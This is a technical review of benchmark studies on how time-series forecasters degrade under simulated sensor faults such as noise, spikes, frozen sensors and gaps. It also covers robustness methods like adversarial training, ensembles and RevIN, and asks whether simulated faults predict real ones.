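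The high ratio came from Spike, which added 0.82 to the error, about eleven times the hand-calculated increase for the last-value forecaster. Windmann and colleagues then examined the 14 PatchTST versions from that run whose clean validation loss was within 3% of the best. Four of them, all with a larger network and a high learning rate, were most vulnerable to spikes and had an average ratio of 2.39. The other ten were most vulnerable to noise and averaged 1.33. The groups' mean clean test errors were 0.340 and 0.336, so clean accuracy would have been almost no help in telling them apart.

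## What the tests have found about forecasting models and about training against faults

When Windmann and colleagues retrained PatchTST on the Beijing data, its degradation ratio rose from 1.38 to 3.46. A single result is weak evidence about a type of model, so comparisons across several datasets are more useful. Windmann and colleagues published such a comparison of nine models in 2025. In 2026, they compared seven forecasters and tested seven methods for making them more robust.

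### Nine models on six datasets

The 2025 datasets cover the electricity use of 321 customers, an electricity transformer (one dataset with hourly readings and one with readings every 15 minutes), a laboratory water circuit, a scaled-down water treatment plant and a public water supply. Each model received 90 readings per sensor and predicted the next 30. The robustness test disturbed 10% of the sensors. The robustness score is the product of the results for ten disturbances, and a score of 1 means the disturbances did not make the forecasts worse. The table shows averages over the six datasets.

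| Model | Type | Test error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Informer | Attention, adapted to long series | 0.355 | 0.475 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.358 | 0.475 |
| RIMs | Several recurrent modules | 0.387 | 0.589 |
| MLP | Fully connected layers | 0.392 | 0.458 |
| TCN | Convolutional | 0.436 | 0.450 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 0.462 | 0.595 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.502 | 0.641 |
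| Mamba | State-space | 0.718 | 0.519 |

DLinear was the most accurate model and had the lowest robustness score. The LSTM had the highest score but the second-highest error. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between test error and robustness score is 0.58, so less accurate models tended to lose less of their accuracy under faults.

The scores make the models look further apart than they are. If all ten disturbances did equal harm, DLinear's score of 0.275 would mean about 0.88 for each, or an error increase of roughly 14%. The LSTM's score would mean about 0.96 for each, or an increase of 5%. By this rough conversion, DLinear's error during a fault is about 0.29, far below the LSTM's error of 0.50 with intact sensors. The scores also varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 0.25 for DLinear and 0.34 for the LSTM, almost as large as the 0.37 difference between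 their averages.

Missing data did the most harm overall, and the recurrent models and Mamba were more robust to it than the others. Some of this advantage may come from the test itself, because the 2025 rule for missing data also changed the hours the model had to predict. In a few cases, removing more readings improved the forecasts, which Windmann and colleagues attribute to the periodic behaviour of the processes.

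They suggest that recurrent networks do well because they emphasise recent readings, so earlier faults matter less. This would help against a temporary fault, but not against noise or an offset that lasts for the whole history. Another possible reason is that a GRU or LSTM makes its forecast from internal values that always stay between −1 and 1, which limits how much even a huge spike can change them. DLinear has no such limit, and a spike twice as high shifts its forecast by twice as much. The study did not test either explanation.

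### Seven forecasters on four datasets

The 2026 benchmark keeps DLinear and the GRU and adds five other forecasters. One of them, TSMixer, consists of fully connected layers that alternately combine readings across time and across channels. Another, Chronos-2, is a foundation model trained on a large collection of other series. Windmann and colleagues used it without further training.

Each table cell gives the clean error, the fault-time error in the model's worst scenario and, in brackets, the degradation ratio. Bold marks the lowest value of each quantity on each dataset. ETTh1 is the hourly electricity-transformer dataset.

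| Model | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → **0.548** (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (**1.18**) |
| GRU | **0.281** → **0.352** (1.25) | 0.346 → **0.368** (**1.06**) | 0.664 → 0.707 (**1.06**) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
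| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | **0.336** → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → **0.728** (1.27) |
| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (**1.15**) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | **0.431** → 0.566 (1.31) | **0.453** → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

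No model is best on all three quantities on any dataset. On the wind-turbine data, the GRU's clean error is 3% higher than ModernTCN's but its error during faults is 7% lower, a trade-off an engineer might accept.

The GRU's result is much less attractive on ETTh1, where it has the lowest ratio (1.06) but a higher clean error (0.664) than the seasonal naive forecaster. DLinear, ModernTCN, TSMixer and PatchTST all have lower errors in their worst fault scenario than the GRU has on clean data. The GRU's ratio may be low partly because the model makes little use of its input history, so a fault that corrupts that history has little effect on its forecasts.

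### Where the studies agree

Only DLinear and the GRU appear in both studies, and ETTh1 is the only shared dataset. The GRU was less sensitive to faults than DLinear in the 2025 study, and it had the lower ratio on every dataset but traffic, three of the four, in the 2026 study. The evidence that DLinear is fragile is less consistent, because it had the highest ratio of all on the Beijing data but the lowest on traffic.

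DLinear's weights help explain this variation. For any linear forecaster, the error that the benchmark's Noise scenario adds on average equals the error it adds to the last-value forecaster times the sum of the forecaster's squared weights. On the Beijing data, noise adds about 0.127 to the last-value forecaster's error and 0.207 to DLinear's, so DLinear's squared weights must add up to about 1.6, and it amplifies noise. On the wind-turbine data, the same calculation gives about 0.7, so DLinear dampens noise there. DLinear has the same architecture in both cases but learned different weights from the two datasets.

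Also in both studies, the most accurate model was not the least affected by faults. In the 2026 study, this was true on all four datasets. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 21 forecasters with four kinds of fault. The last-value forecaster ranked last for accuracy on clean data but fourth for robustness.

Their results also show that a robustness ranking can be misleading. The seasonal naive forecaster ranked 13th for robustness, although its average error was lower than the last-value forecaster's both on clean data (0.905 against 1.238) and under faults (118.5 against 129.5). Errors above 100 indicate much stronger faults than those in SensorFault-Bench. Most of the increase in the last-value forecaster's error came from one kind of fault, which raised it by about 27,400%, while two other kinds had no effect.

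### Foundation models

A foundation model can forecast without a training period, which makes it attractive for a new plant with little data of its own. Chronos-2 did not do well at this in the 2026 benchmark. Its clean error was about the same as the last-value forecaster's on the Beijing data (0.349 against 0.353) and slightly higher on the wind-turbine data. It had the second-lowest degradation ratio on both datasets, but a low ratio is of little use when repeating the latest reading is just as accurate.

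Chronos-2's clean forecasts were better on ETTh1 and traffic, but there it had the highest ratios of all seven forecasters. Frozen sensors (StuckSensor) did the most harm. In the traffic data, they raised its error by 91%, to 1.150, compared with 12% for the worst value fault and 32% for the worst timing fault. Always predicting the training mean would give an expected error of about 1, so with frozen sensors Chronos-2 may have been worse than a forecast that ignores the sensors.

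Windmann and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a model trained on the traffic data has learned how those roads normally behave, while Chronos-2 has to infer from 96 hours of readings whether a flat stretch comes from a failed sensor or a steady process. They propose testing this by giving the model a mask that marks the faulty readings.

*Baguan-TS* (2026), which presents a competing foundation model, reports a different weakness. On the electricity-price dataset epf_fr, TabPFN-TS, a forecaster built on a model for tables, had the best score on clean data, but its performance fell sharply with random noise, especially once the noise had a standard deviation of at least a tenth of the series' own. This would be a mild fault in SensorFault-Bench, where noise goes up to a full standard deviation. But the test covers a single dataset, and the developers of a rival model ran it.

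Toner and colleagues (2025), whom Windmann and colleagues cite, found that foundation models were less accurate than a seasonal naive forecaster on cloud computing data, and that some of their forecasts were chaotic. All these results concern particular models and do not show that training on many series makes a forecaster fragile in general. Chronos-2 withstood noise on the traffic data well, while TabPFN-TS had trouble with noise on epf_fr.

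### Why noise does most harm on some datasets and gaps on others

Value faults (drift, attenuation, noise and spikes) were the worst class for all seven forecasters on the wind-turbine data and for six of the seven on the Beijing data. On the ETTh1 and traffic data, availability faults (frozen sensors and missing data) were always the worst class.

The naive forecaster shows how this can happen. Noise adds about 0.13 to its error on every dataset, because each predicted value copies one reading, and that reading is about equally likely to be noisy on any dataset. The effect of a gap depends on which readings the forecaster copies. On the Beijing and wind-turbine data, it copies only the latest reading, and MissingData reaches that reading in about 1.4% of histories. On ETTh1 and traffic, it repeats the whole latest day, and a gap overlaps that day in about 35% of histories. If the gap starts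 at night and covers the morning rush hour, forward fill replaces the rush hour with night-time traffic, and the forecaster copies this mistake into all four days of its forecast. Gaps add 0.18 to its error on ETTh1 and 0.27 on traffic, more than noise does. Trained models probably have a similar problem on data with a strong daily rhythm, because they need the shape of the previous days.

The datasets also differ in how many series the models forecast (one for Beijing and the wind turbine, all for ETTh1 and traffic) and how far ahead (6 or 96 hours). To separate the effects of these two differences, Windmann and colleagues trained the forecasters on four versions of the ETTh1 task, predicting either all seven channels or only the oil temperature, and either 6 or 96 hours ahead. They kept the input history and the faults the same.

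| Forecast target | Horizon | Clean error | Degradation ratio | Worst class of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven channels | 96 hours | 0.431–0.664 | 1.06–1.45 | Availability for all seven forecasters |
| All seven channels | 6 hours | 0.242–0.465 | 1.19–1.64 | Availability for six, value for DLinear |
| Oil temperature | 96 hours | 0.103–0.142 | 1.40–1.97 | Value for all seven forecasters |
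| Oil temperature | 6 hours | 0.018–0.022 | 5.60–7.50 | Value for all seven forecasters |

Changing the target affected which class of fault was worst much more than changing the horizon did. At 96 hours, the worst scenario for all seven forecasters changed from an availability fault to a value fault when oil temperature became the only target. At 6 hours, the same change occurred for six of them, while DLinear's worst scenario was a value fault in both versions. Shortening the horizon changed the class only once, for DLinear with all seven channels. The ratios in the last row are very high mostly because the clean errors are small. The faults added 0.09 to 0.14 to the error there, similar to the 0.06 to 0.13 they added for 96-hour forecasts of the same temperature.

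The experiment changed the kind of target as well as the number, so it doesn't show that the number of targets decides which fault is worst. The six other channels record electrical load, which changes quickly, whereas oil temperature changes slowly. Forward fill estimates a slowly changing quantity well, so a gap does little damage, but noise of the same standardised size is large compared with its usual hourly changes.

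The naive forecaster handles each series separately, so its error over seven series is the average of seven individual errors. The number of targets alone therefore cannot change its worst fault, yet its worst scenario switched from MissingData to Noise. For this forecaster, the cause must be that oil temperature behaves differently from the other channels. Repeating the experiment with each load channel as the only target would show whether the same is true of the trained models.

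### Training that makes a model less sensitive

Some methods for improving robustness change the training, while others combine or adjust the forecasts of finished models. Windmann and colleagues tested the methods on DLinear, the GRU, ModernTCN, TSMixer and PatchTST, and compared each result with that of the same type of model without the method. They did not test RevIN, which normalises each input history, on PatchTST, because PatchTST already includes such a step. The table gives the average change in the degradation ratio, with the range over three training runs. Negative numbers mean that the model became less sensitive.

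| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Randomised training | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Ensemble | −0.42 to +0.09 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.02 |
| RevIN | +0.04 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.14 | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.27 to +0.29 |
| Training on other simulated faults | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 to −0.01 |

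**Adversarial training** prepares a model for the most harmful small change to its input. For each training history, the program uses the model's gradients to find which direction to move each reading to increase the error fastest. It moves the readings a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats this several times. The program then trains the model on the altered history with the correct target.

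**Randomised training** skips the search and adds random noise to the training histories.

The effect of both methods is easiest to calculate for a linear forecaster with weights $w_i$ and a clean error of $e$ on some forecast. If adversarial training may change each reading by up to $\epsilon$, and randomised training adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared errors that the model learns to reduce are

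$$\text{adversarial: } \Big(|e|+\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2 \qquad \text{randomised: } e^2+\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$$

Both kinds of training penalise large weights, which pushes a linear model away from extrapolating trends and towards averaging. A forecaster that continues the latest trend gives the latest reading a weight of 2 and the one before it a weight of −1, so changing each reading by 0.1 can shift its forecast by up to 0.3. The same changes can shift an average of four readings by at most 0.1.

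This fits DLinear's results on the Beijing data. Adversarial training lowered its error during faults from 0.536 to 0.425 and left its error on clean data almost unchanged. Noise therefore adds at most 0.097 to its error after training. The sum of its squared weights must have fallen from about 1.6 to less than 0.8, which means the large weights had contributed almost nothing to its accuracy on clean data.

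The models that were most sensitive at the start gained the most:

| Model, Beijing data | Ratio before | Ratio after adversarial training | Fault-time error before | Fault-time error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1.63 | 1.29 | 0.536 | 0.425 |
| ModernTCN | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.452 | 0.414 |
| PatchTST | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.465 | 0.430 |
| GRU | 1.25 | 1.23 | 0.352 | 0.362 |
| TSMixer | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.414 | 0.397 |

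The order of the gains was almost the same in the two repeat runs. But even without training against faults, the GRU had a lower error during faults than every other model had with it. On this dataset, switching to the GRU would have reduced that error more than training a fragile model against faults.

Neither adversarial nor randomised training did much on ETTh1 or traffic, where gaps and frozen sensors are the main problem. Smaller weights reduce the influence of a wrong reading, but they cannot recover rush-hour readings that forward fill has replaced with an earlier value. Where the methods did work, adversarial training reduced accuracy less. It raised the average clean error on the Beijing data by at most 0.004, compared with 0.020 to 0.026 for randomised training. TSMixer accounted for most of the increase under randomised training.

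### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several trained models, for example by averaging them. If $M$ models have errors with mean zero, the same variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the error of their average has the variance

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the mean squared error by 16%. An ensemble is only a partial defence against sensor faults, however, because all its members receive the same corrupted history. If an offset shifts every forecast by half a unit, it also shifts the average by half a unit.

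In the benchmark, ensembles reduced the average clean error on all four datasets in all three runs, and the average fault-time error in every case except one run on the Beijing data. The degradation ratio changed little on ETTh1 and traffic, so much of this improvement was better forecasting in general. An ensemble also needs no access to a model's internals, so it can combine forecasters from different suppliers.

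The results for PatchTST on the Beijing data show the risk. In one run, the single network was extremely sensitive to spikes, and the ensemble lowered the ratio from 3.46 to 1.39. In another run, the ensemble raised the ratio from 1.35 to 1.91, likely because it included networks with the same weakness to spikes. Windmann and colleagues chose the ensembles by their accuracy on clean validation data, which does not reveal this weakness.

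Two other methods did less well. Randomised smoothing makes forecasts from many noisy copies of the same history, drops the most extreme forecasts and combines the rest. On the traffic data, it lowered the ratio by about 0.02 but slightly raised the clean and fault-time errors. Adaptive robust loss changes how strongly large forecast errors count during training. On the wind-turbine data, it raised the clean error by at least 0.040 and the fault-time error by at least 0.066. This loss is designed for outliers in the values a model learns to predict, so it does not directly protect against faulty inputs at forecast time.

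### RevIN and the level of the history

Many processes change their level over time. A road carries more traffic after a new estate opens nearby, and a model trained on the old level may then forecast too little. RevIN, short for Reversible Instance Normalization, is meant to solve this problem. It calculates the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of each channel over the current input history, and the network $g$ receives only the normalised readings. At the end, RevIN restores the original level and scale:

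$$\hat{y}=m+s\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)$$

Now suppose a sensor fault adds a constant offset $b$ to the whole history. The mean becomes $m+b$, while the standard deviation stays the same. The two offsets cancel inside the network's input, but RevIN adds the higher mean back at the end:

$$\hat{y}'=(m+b)+s\,g\!\left(\frac{(x+b)-(m+b)}{s}\right)=\hat{y}+b$$

The forecast therefore shifts by the whole offset, whatever the network has learned. A model without RevIN can learn to shift its forecast by less. For example, the forecaster that predicts half the last value shifts its forecast by only half the offset. A single channel does not show whether its level changed because of the process or the sensor, and RevIN always treats the change as real.

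If the faulty channel is an input but not a target, RevIN removes the offset and never adds it back. On the Beijing data, it should therefore protect the PM2.5 forecast from a biased thermometer but not from a biased PM2.5 sensor.

In the benchmark, RevIN raised the average degradation ratio and the average fault-time error on every dataset in all three runs. But it lowered the average clean error by at least 0.042 on ETTh1 and at least 0.050 on traffic. The lower clean error explains part of the increase in the ratios on those two datasets, but not the increase in fault-time error.

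The offset calculation may explain part of these results, but only part, and this has not been tested. If the whole offset reaches the forecast, the Drift scenario adds about 0.07 to the error on the traffic data. The error of DLinear with RevIN rose by 0.21 in its worst scenario on that data, so some other fault must have raised the error more than Drift did.

Frozen sensors are a good candidate. Windmann and colleagues found that RevIN made the models more sensitive to both Drift and StuckSensor on all four datasets, and that it also raised the average error itself under StuckSensor. If a sensor freezes at a value $c$ for a fraction $q$ of the history, and the missing readings would have had the usual mean $m$, the calculated mean becomes

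$$m'=m+q\,(c-m)$$

If a road sensor freezes at a rush-hour value two units above the mean for half of the history, the calculated mean rises by one unit. When RevIN restores the forecast's level using that mean, the forecast is one unit too high unless the network's output compensates. The frozen stretch also changes the standard deviation, which changes the size of the predicted daily swings.

PatchTST's normalisation may be one reason for its high ratio of 1.68 on traffic. Adding RevIN brought TSMixer to 1.64, ModernTCN to 1.60 and the GRU to 1.53 on the same data, much closer to PatchTST than before. Removing the normalisation from PatchTST would be a more direct test. Another would be to compare models with and without RevIN on level shifts, which the TSRBench benchmark (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses as one of its two corruptions, alongside spikes.

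RevIN can still be the right choice. On ETTh1, it lowered the GRU's clean error from 0.664 to 0.523 and its fault-time error from 0.707 to 0.667, although the robustness score, the ratio of fault-time error to clean error, worsened from 1.06 to 1.27. When Windmann and colleagues gave more weight to mild faults, RevIN reduced the average fault-time error on ETTh1 by 0.029 and left it nearly unchanged on traffic. An engineer whose process often changes level and whose sensors rarely fail would probably accept the added sensitivity to faults.

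### Training on other simulated faults

The last method trains models on the seven fault families that SensorFault-Bench keeps separate from its eight scored scenarios. Six of these families come from *From Faults to Features* by Brandt, Pütz and colleagues (2025), who pretrained models of vehicle dynamics to withstand sensor failures.

Training on these families had little effect on the Beijing data, where noise is the main problem. The average improvement was between 0.02 and 0.03 for the four models other than PatchTST, whose ratio varied greatly between runs. In the first run, randomised training improved the same four models by 0.15. But the comparison is not a fair test of how well robustness carries over to unfamiliar faults, because randomised training included something very close to the benchmark's Noise scenario, whereas the seven families contain no noise.

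The best result was on traffic, where the average ratio fell in all three runs. Almost all of this came from one model:

| Change in ratio, traffic data | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | −0.174 | −0.087 | −0.244 |
| Average of the other four models | +0.012 | +0.010 | +0.007 |

PatchTST's worst scenario on traffic is MissingData, which resembles the PacketLoss family used in training because both fill gaps with the last reading. Its improvement is therefore evidence that training on one kind of gap can help with another, but not that training on one fault helps against a different kind of fault. The other four models did not benefit, even though their worst scenario was also MissingData.

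Windmann and colleagues also tried using faults to select models. They normally chose each method's settings by its error on clean validation data, but in a separate check they chose the settings with the lowest error in the worst scenario on corrupted validation data. This changed the choice in 18 of 28 searches. The benefit of fault training grew from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing data and from 0.025 to 0.065 on traffic, and the average clean error over all methods fell slightly on every dataset.

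This check used the eight scored faults for selection, so preparation was no longer separate from the test. That is a serious drawback for a researcher who wants to know how a model performs under unknown faults. The procedure is still sensible for an engineer who already knows which faults a plant suffers from, provided that the final test uses new data. It takes little work because it only requires testing existing models, and it could also have revealed PatchTST's weakness to spikes.

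### Faults in the training data

In all the experiments above, the researchers added faults to the training data only when they wanted the model to learn from them. In a real plant, a sensor may be faulty while the training data is being collected. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator* by training on corrupted data and testing on clean data. The same mismatch occurs when a technician repairs a faulty sensor after the model has been trained.

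Their task was classification, not forecasting. From 17 sensors on a hydraulic rig, a model had to recognise the condition of the cooler, a valve, the pump and the accumulator, a vessel that stores pressure. The models were a single decision tree and a random forest of 100 trees. Instead of the full signals, they received the mean and the variance of each sensor's readings. For a signal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected effects of an added offset $b$ and of added noise with variance $\tau^2$ are:

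| Fault | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\mu$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Offset | $\mu+b$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Noise | $\mu$ | $\sigma^2+\tau^2$ |

The experiments largely confirmed this. Offsets quickly reduced the accuracy of models that used only means and had no effect on those that used only variances. Noise reduced the accuracy of the variance models almost at once. When Adams and colleagues added noise to the least important sensors first, the models that used means stayed accurate until more than ten sensors were noisy. They then lost accuracy because the average of a limited number of random errors is not exactly zero. Models that used both features lost accuracy more slowly than those that used only the vulnerable one.

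A fault in one sensor made almost no difference, however large it was. The other 16 sensors evidently provided enough information to identify the condition of the rig. The random forest was also less affected by faults than the single tree, probably because its trees do not all rely on the same sensors. An ensemble of forecasters is less protected in this way if every member depends on the latest readings of the same target sensor.

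The variance feature is unaffected by an offset because it ignores the signal's level. Classifiers can often do without the level, but a forecasting model needs it to predict tomorrow's temperature in degrees, so the feature's success does not carry over directly to forecasting. RevIN also removes the level from the network's input, but the offset returns when RevIN converts the output back into degrees.

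## Whether a simulated fault can stand for a real one

The forecasting results so far come from faults that a program added to recorded data. An engineer who uses them to choose a model for a real plant relies on four claims:

1. A model receives only recorded values, so a fault's effect on those values matters and its physical cause does not.
2. The process would have behaved the same way without the fault.
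3. It is enough to test faults one at a time.
4. Models that rank well under simulated faults also rank well under recorded ones.

The choice of model depends most directly on the rankings. They could survive an imperfect simulation, provided its errors affect all models about equally.

### Only recorded values reach the model

A trained forecaster is a fixed function, so it gives the same forecast for the same history, whether a corroded contact or a line of code caused the fault. But a simulated history is hard to match to a real one, because the cause of a real fault often determines when it happens and which sensors it affects. A sensor that fails when it overheats will fail in hot hours, whereas SensorFault-Bench sets the time of each fault without regard to the data.

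The timing of a simulated fault can matter even when its values are realistic. Suppose a model's forecasts are half a degree too low in hot hours and half a degree too high in cool ones, and a fault lowers every forecast by a further half degree. The squared error rises from 0.25 to 1 in hot hours and falls from 0.25 to 0 in cool ones. A test that places the fault in hot and cool hours equally often gives an average squared error of 0.5. If the real fault occurs only in hot hours, the average error during the fault is 1, twice the test's estimate.

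The objection narrows the claim but does not refute it. A tester only has to put the fault in the hot hours and alter any other channels that the heat disturbs, without simulating the overheating itself.

The exact formula used to simulate a fault may matter less. Windmann and colleagues checked this for TimeCompress, which makes a channel run too fast until it reaches the end of the history and then repeats the final reading. On average, 29% of the altered readings are such repeats. They replaced the scenario with a warp that runs too fast at first and too slowly later, which keeps it within the chosen 48 hours. On three datasets, the seven forecasters ranked similarly under both versions, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.96. On the Beijing data the correlation was −0.57, but the new warp changed the error by no more than 1%, so the ranking reflects tiny differences.

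### A control loop that hides the fault

The recorded future values are the right forecasting target only if the simulated fault would not have affected the process being measured. That is a safe assumption for Beijing's air, which does not respond to a faulty pollution sensor, but not for a heated tank whose controller relies on the faulty thermometer.

Suppose the controller reads the thermometer every hour and changes the tank's temperature by half the difference between the reading and the set point of 60 °C. From hour 1, the thermometer reads 4 °C too low. To simulate this fault, a tester would subtract 4 °C from a record of the healthy tank, which stays at 60 °C.

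| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature with the real fault, °C | 60 | 62 | 63 | 63.5 | 63.75 | 64 |
| Reading with the real fault, °C | 56 | 58 | 59 | 59.5 | 59.75 | 60 |
| Reading with the simulated fault, °C | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

With the real fault, the reading returns to its set point while the tank settles 4 °C too hot. The simulated reading stays at 56 °C, a value the controller would soon have corrected.

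The difference can change which forecaster looks better. The next table gives the squared error of a forecast one hour ahead. For the real fault, the target is the true temperature.

| Forecaster | Simulated fault | Real fault, forecast made at hour 1 | Real fault, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 16 | 36 | 16 |
| Always 60 °C | 0 | 4 | 16 |

In the simulation, the fault appears not to affect the constant forecast. In the plant, both forecasters end up equally wrong, because both predict 60 °C for a tank at 64 °C. If the engineer scored them against the thermometer's later readings, both would eventually have an error of zero, and the fault would not show in the scores.

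A real sensor fault would still show up in the heater's power. In a room at 20 °C, a tank at 64 °C loses about 10% more heat than one at 60 °C, so the heater needs more power to hold a reading that looks normal. A model that receives the heater's power could learn to use this difference. The simulated history does not contain it, because the heater record comes from the healthy tank.

Simulated faults are a fair approximation when nothing acts on the sensor's readings, or when the controller responds slowly compared with the forecast horizon. But people or machines act on the readings of many sensors. In the treatment plants that Hansen and colleagues studied, operators moved the set point to suit a drifting sensor. Road traffic can also respond to a detector fault. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026)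 mentions that traffic centres use forecasts from road detectors for ramp metering, which controls how many cars enter a motorway.

A better test would put the fault inside a simulated plant, between the sensor and the controller, and let the process respond. One of the datasets that Brandt and colleagues use comes from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, but they add their faults to the finished records, so the plant never responds. Injecting the same faults while the simulation runs would show how much the response matters, although the result would depend on how well the simulator matches a real plant.

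### Faults that share a cause

SensorFault-Bench corrupts several channels at once, but with only one kind of fault, and it picks the channels at random. A failing power supply, by contrast, affects the sensors connected to it, often shifting their readings in the same direction.

Suppose a forecaster averages ten neighbouring sensors. An offset of 0.5 units on one of them shifts the forecast by 0.05 and adds 0.0025 to the squared error. If all ten have offsets of that size in random directions, the expected increase is 0.025. If a falling supply voltage shifts all ten by 0.5 in the same direction, the increase is 0.25, a hundred times the effect of one faulty sensor.

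Faults in a single channel can also make each other worse. A dying battery may cause a spike just before the sensor stops reporting, and forward fill then copies that spike into every missing hour. The strongest spike, 7.5 units, gives a mean squared change of 0.59 on its own. If a 48-hour gap follows and is forward-filled with the spike, the change is about 29. Neither the Spike test nor the MissingData test reveals this effect.

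Shabanpour and colleagues tested what happens when many sensors disappear together, using a forecaster that pools information from all the detectors in a motorway network to forecast each one. On the PEMS03 network, with every detector working, pooling reduced the error by 42.9% compared with forecasting each detector from its own history. They then removed half the detectors' readings for the whole input history, replaced them with each detector's training mean, and scored only the detectors that still worked.

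Pooling's advantage of 42.9% became a disadvantage of 7.4%. The healthy detectors' records were intact, but the model treated the filled-in values as readings and used them in every forecast. On the three motorway networks, the advantage of pooling fell by 10.2 to 50.3 percentage points.

To fix this, Shabanpour and colleagues trained the model to estimate its internal representation of each missing detector from the detectors that still report. On PEMS03, this preserved a 42.0% advantage. The method requires missing detectors to be identified first. This is easy when no data arrive, but a stuck detector keeps sending plausible numbers and would go unnoticed without a separate fault check.

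It makes sense to test faults separately first, because a combined test doesn't show which fault made the forecast worse, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The eight scenarios already form 28 pairs, before accounting for order, timing or choice of sensors. A sensible compromise is to add the few combinations with a known common cause, such as a low battery followed by silence, or the loss of a gateway.

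### A sensor that is stuck now

Operators probably worry most about a fault that is still in progress when they need a forecast. SensorFault-Bench rarely tests this case because of how it places temporary faults. In a history of $n$ readings, a fault lasting $l$ readings can start anywhere from the second reading to reading $n-l+1$. That gives $n-l$ possible placements, and only the last of them includes the latest reading:

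$$P(\text{latest reading is faulty})=\frac{1}{n-l}$$

With 96 readings and a gap of 48, the latest reading is missing in 1 of 48 placements, or 2.1%.

In operation, the same fault changes position in the forecaster's history from one forecast to the next. If the forecaster runs every hour, the gap enters at the recent end of the history, moves back and leaves at the old end. With a history of $n$ hourly readings and a gap of $l$ readings, the gap affects $n+l-1$ forecasts, and in $l$ of them the latest reading is faulty. For the 48-hour gap and a 96-hour history, the latest reading is faulty in 48 of the 143 affected forecasts.

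| Length of fault | Latest reading faulty in the benchmark | Latest reading faulty in affected hourly forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 24 hours | 1.4% | 20% |
| 48 hours | 2.1% | 34% |
| 72 hours (StuckSensor only) | 4.2% | 43% |

The exception is a StuckSensor fault at full severity. It lasts 95 hours and always includes the latest reading.

Random placement can hide how much a gap degrades a forecast. In a process with a variance of 1 whose correlation with its own past falls by 10% an hour, a last-value forecaster predicting one hour ahead has an expected squared error of $2(1-0.9)=0.20$. At the end of a 24-hour gap, it repeats a reading taken 25 hours before the hour it predicts, and its error rises to $2(1-0.9^{25})\approx1.86$, more than nine times as high. When a program places 24-hour gaps at random, 1 in 72 has this effect, so the average error is 0.22 and the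 degradation ratio is only 1.1.

None of the published sensitivity checks varied the placement rule, so its effect on the model rankings is unknown. Random placement is a reasonable test of how well a model copes with a fault that has usually ended. In the main experiment by Shabanpour and colleagues and the stuck-sensor test by Brandt and colleagues, the fault instead fills the whole history, so the model has no earlier good readings from that sensor. It is easy to add the case in between, where the fault follows some good readings and is still active when the history ends, by always starting the fault at reading $n-l+1$. A tester should report that result separately, because averaging it with results for faults that have ended would hide it again.

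### Do the rankings carry over to real faults?

Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly for photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were simulated, such as added noise, blur or fog. Others used new, unaltered photographs, including those in ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues collected to replicate the original ImageNet test set.

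A classifier that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on new ones too. To remove this advantage, Taori and colleagues calculated what they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the standard test, and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy under the changed conditions. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy that an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy would reach under those conditions. A positive $\rho$ therefore means that $f$ is more robust than expected from its standard accuracy.

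Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to simulated corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so a linear fit on one would explain about 6% of the variation in the other. Some simulated changes were more predictive than others, but none predicted reliably across the study's real test sets.

This is a serious warning, but it is not a direct test of simulated faults. The ImageNetV2 photographs differ from the original test set in ways subtler than fog or noise, so a model could be good at recognizing objects in real fog and still do no better on these photographs.

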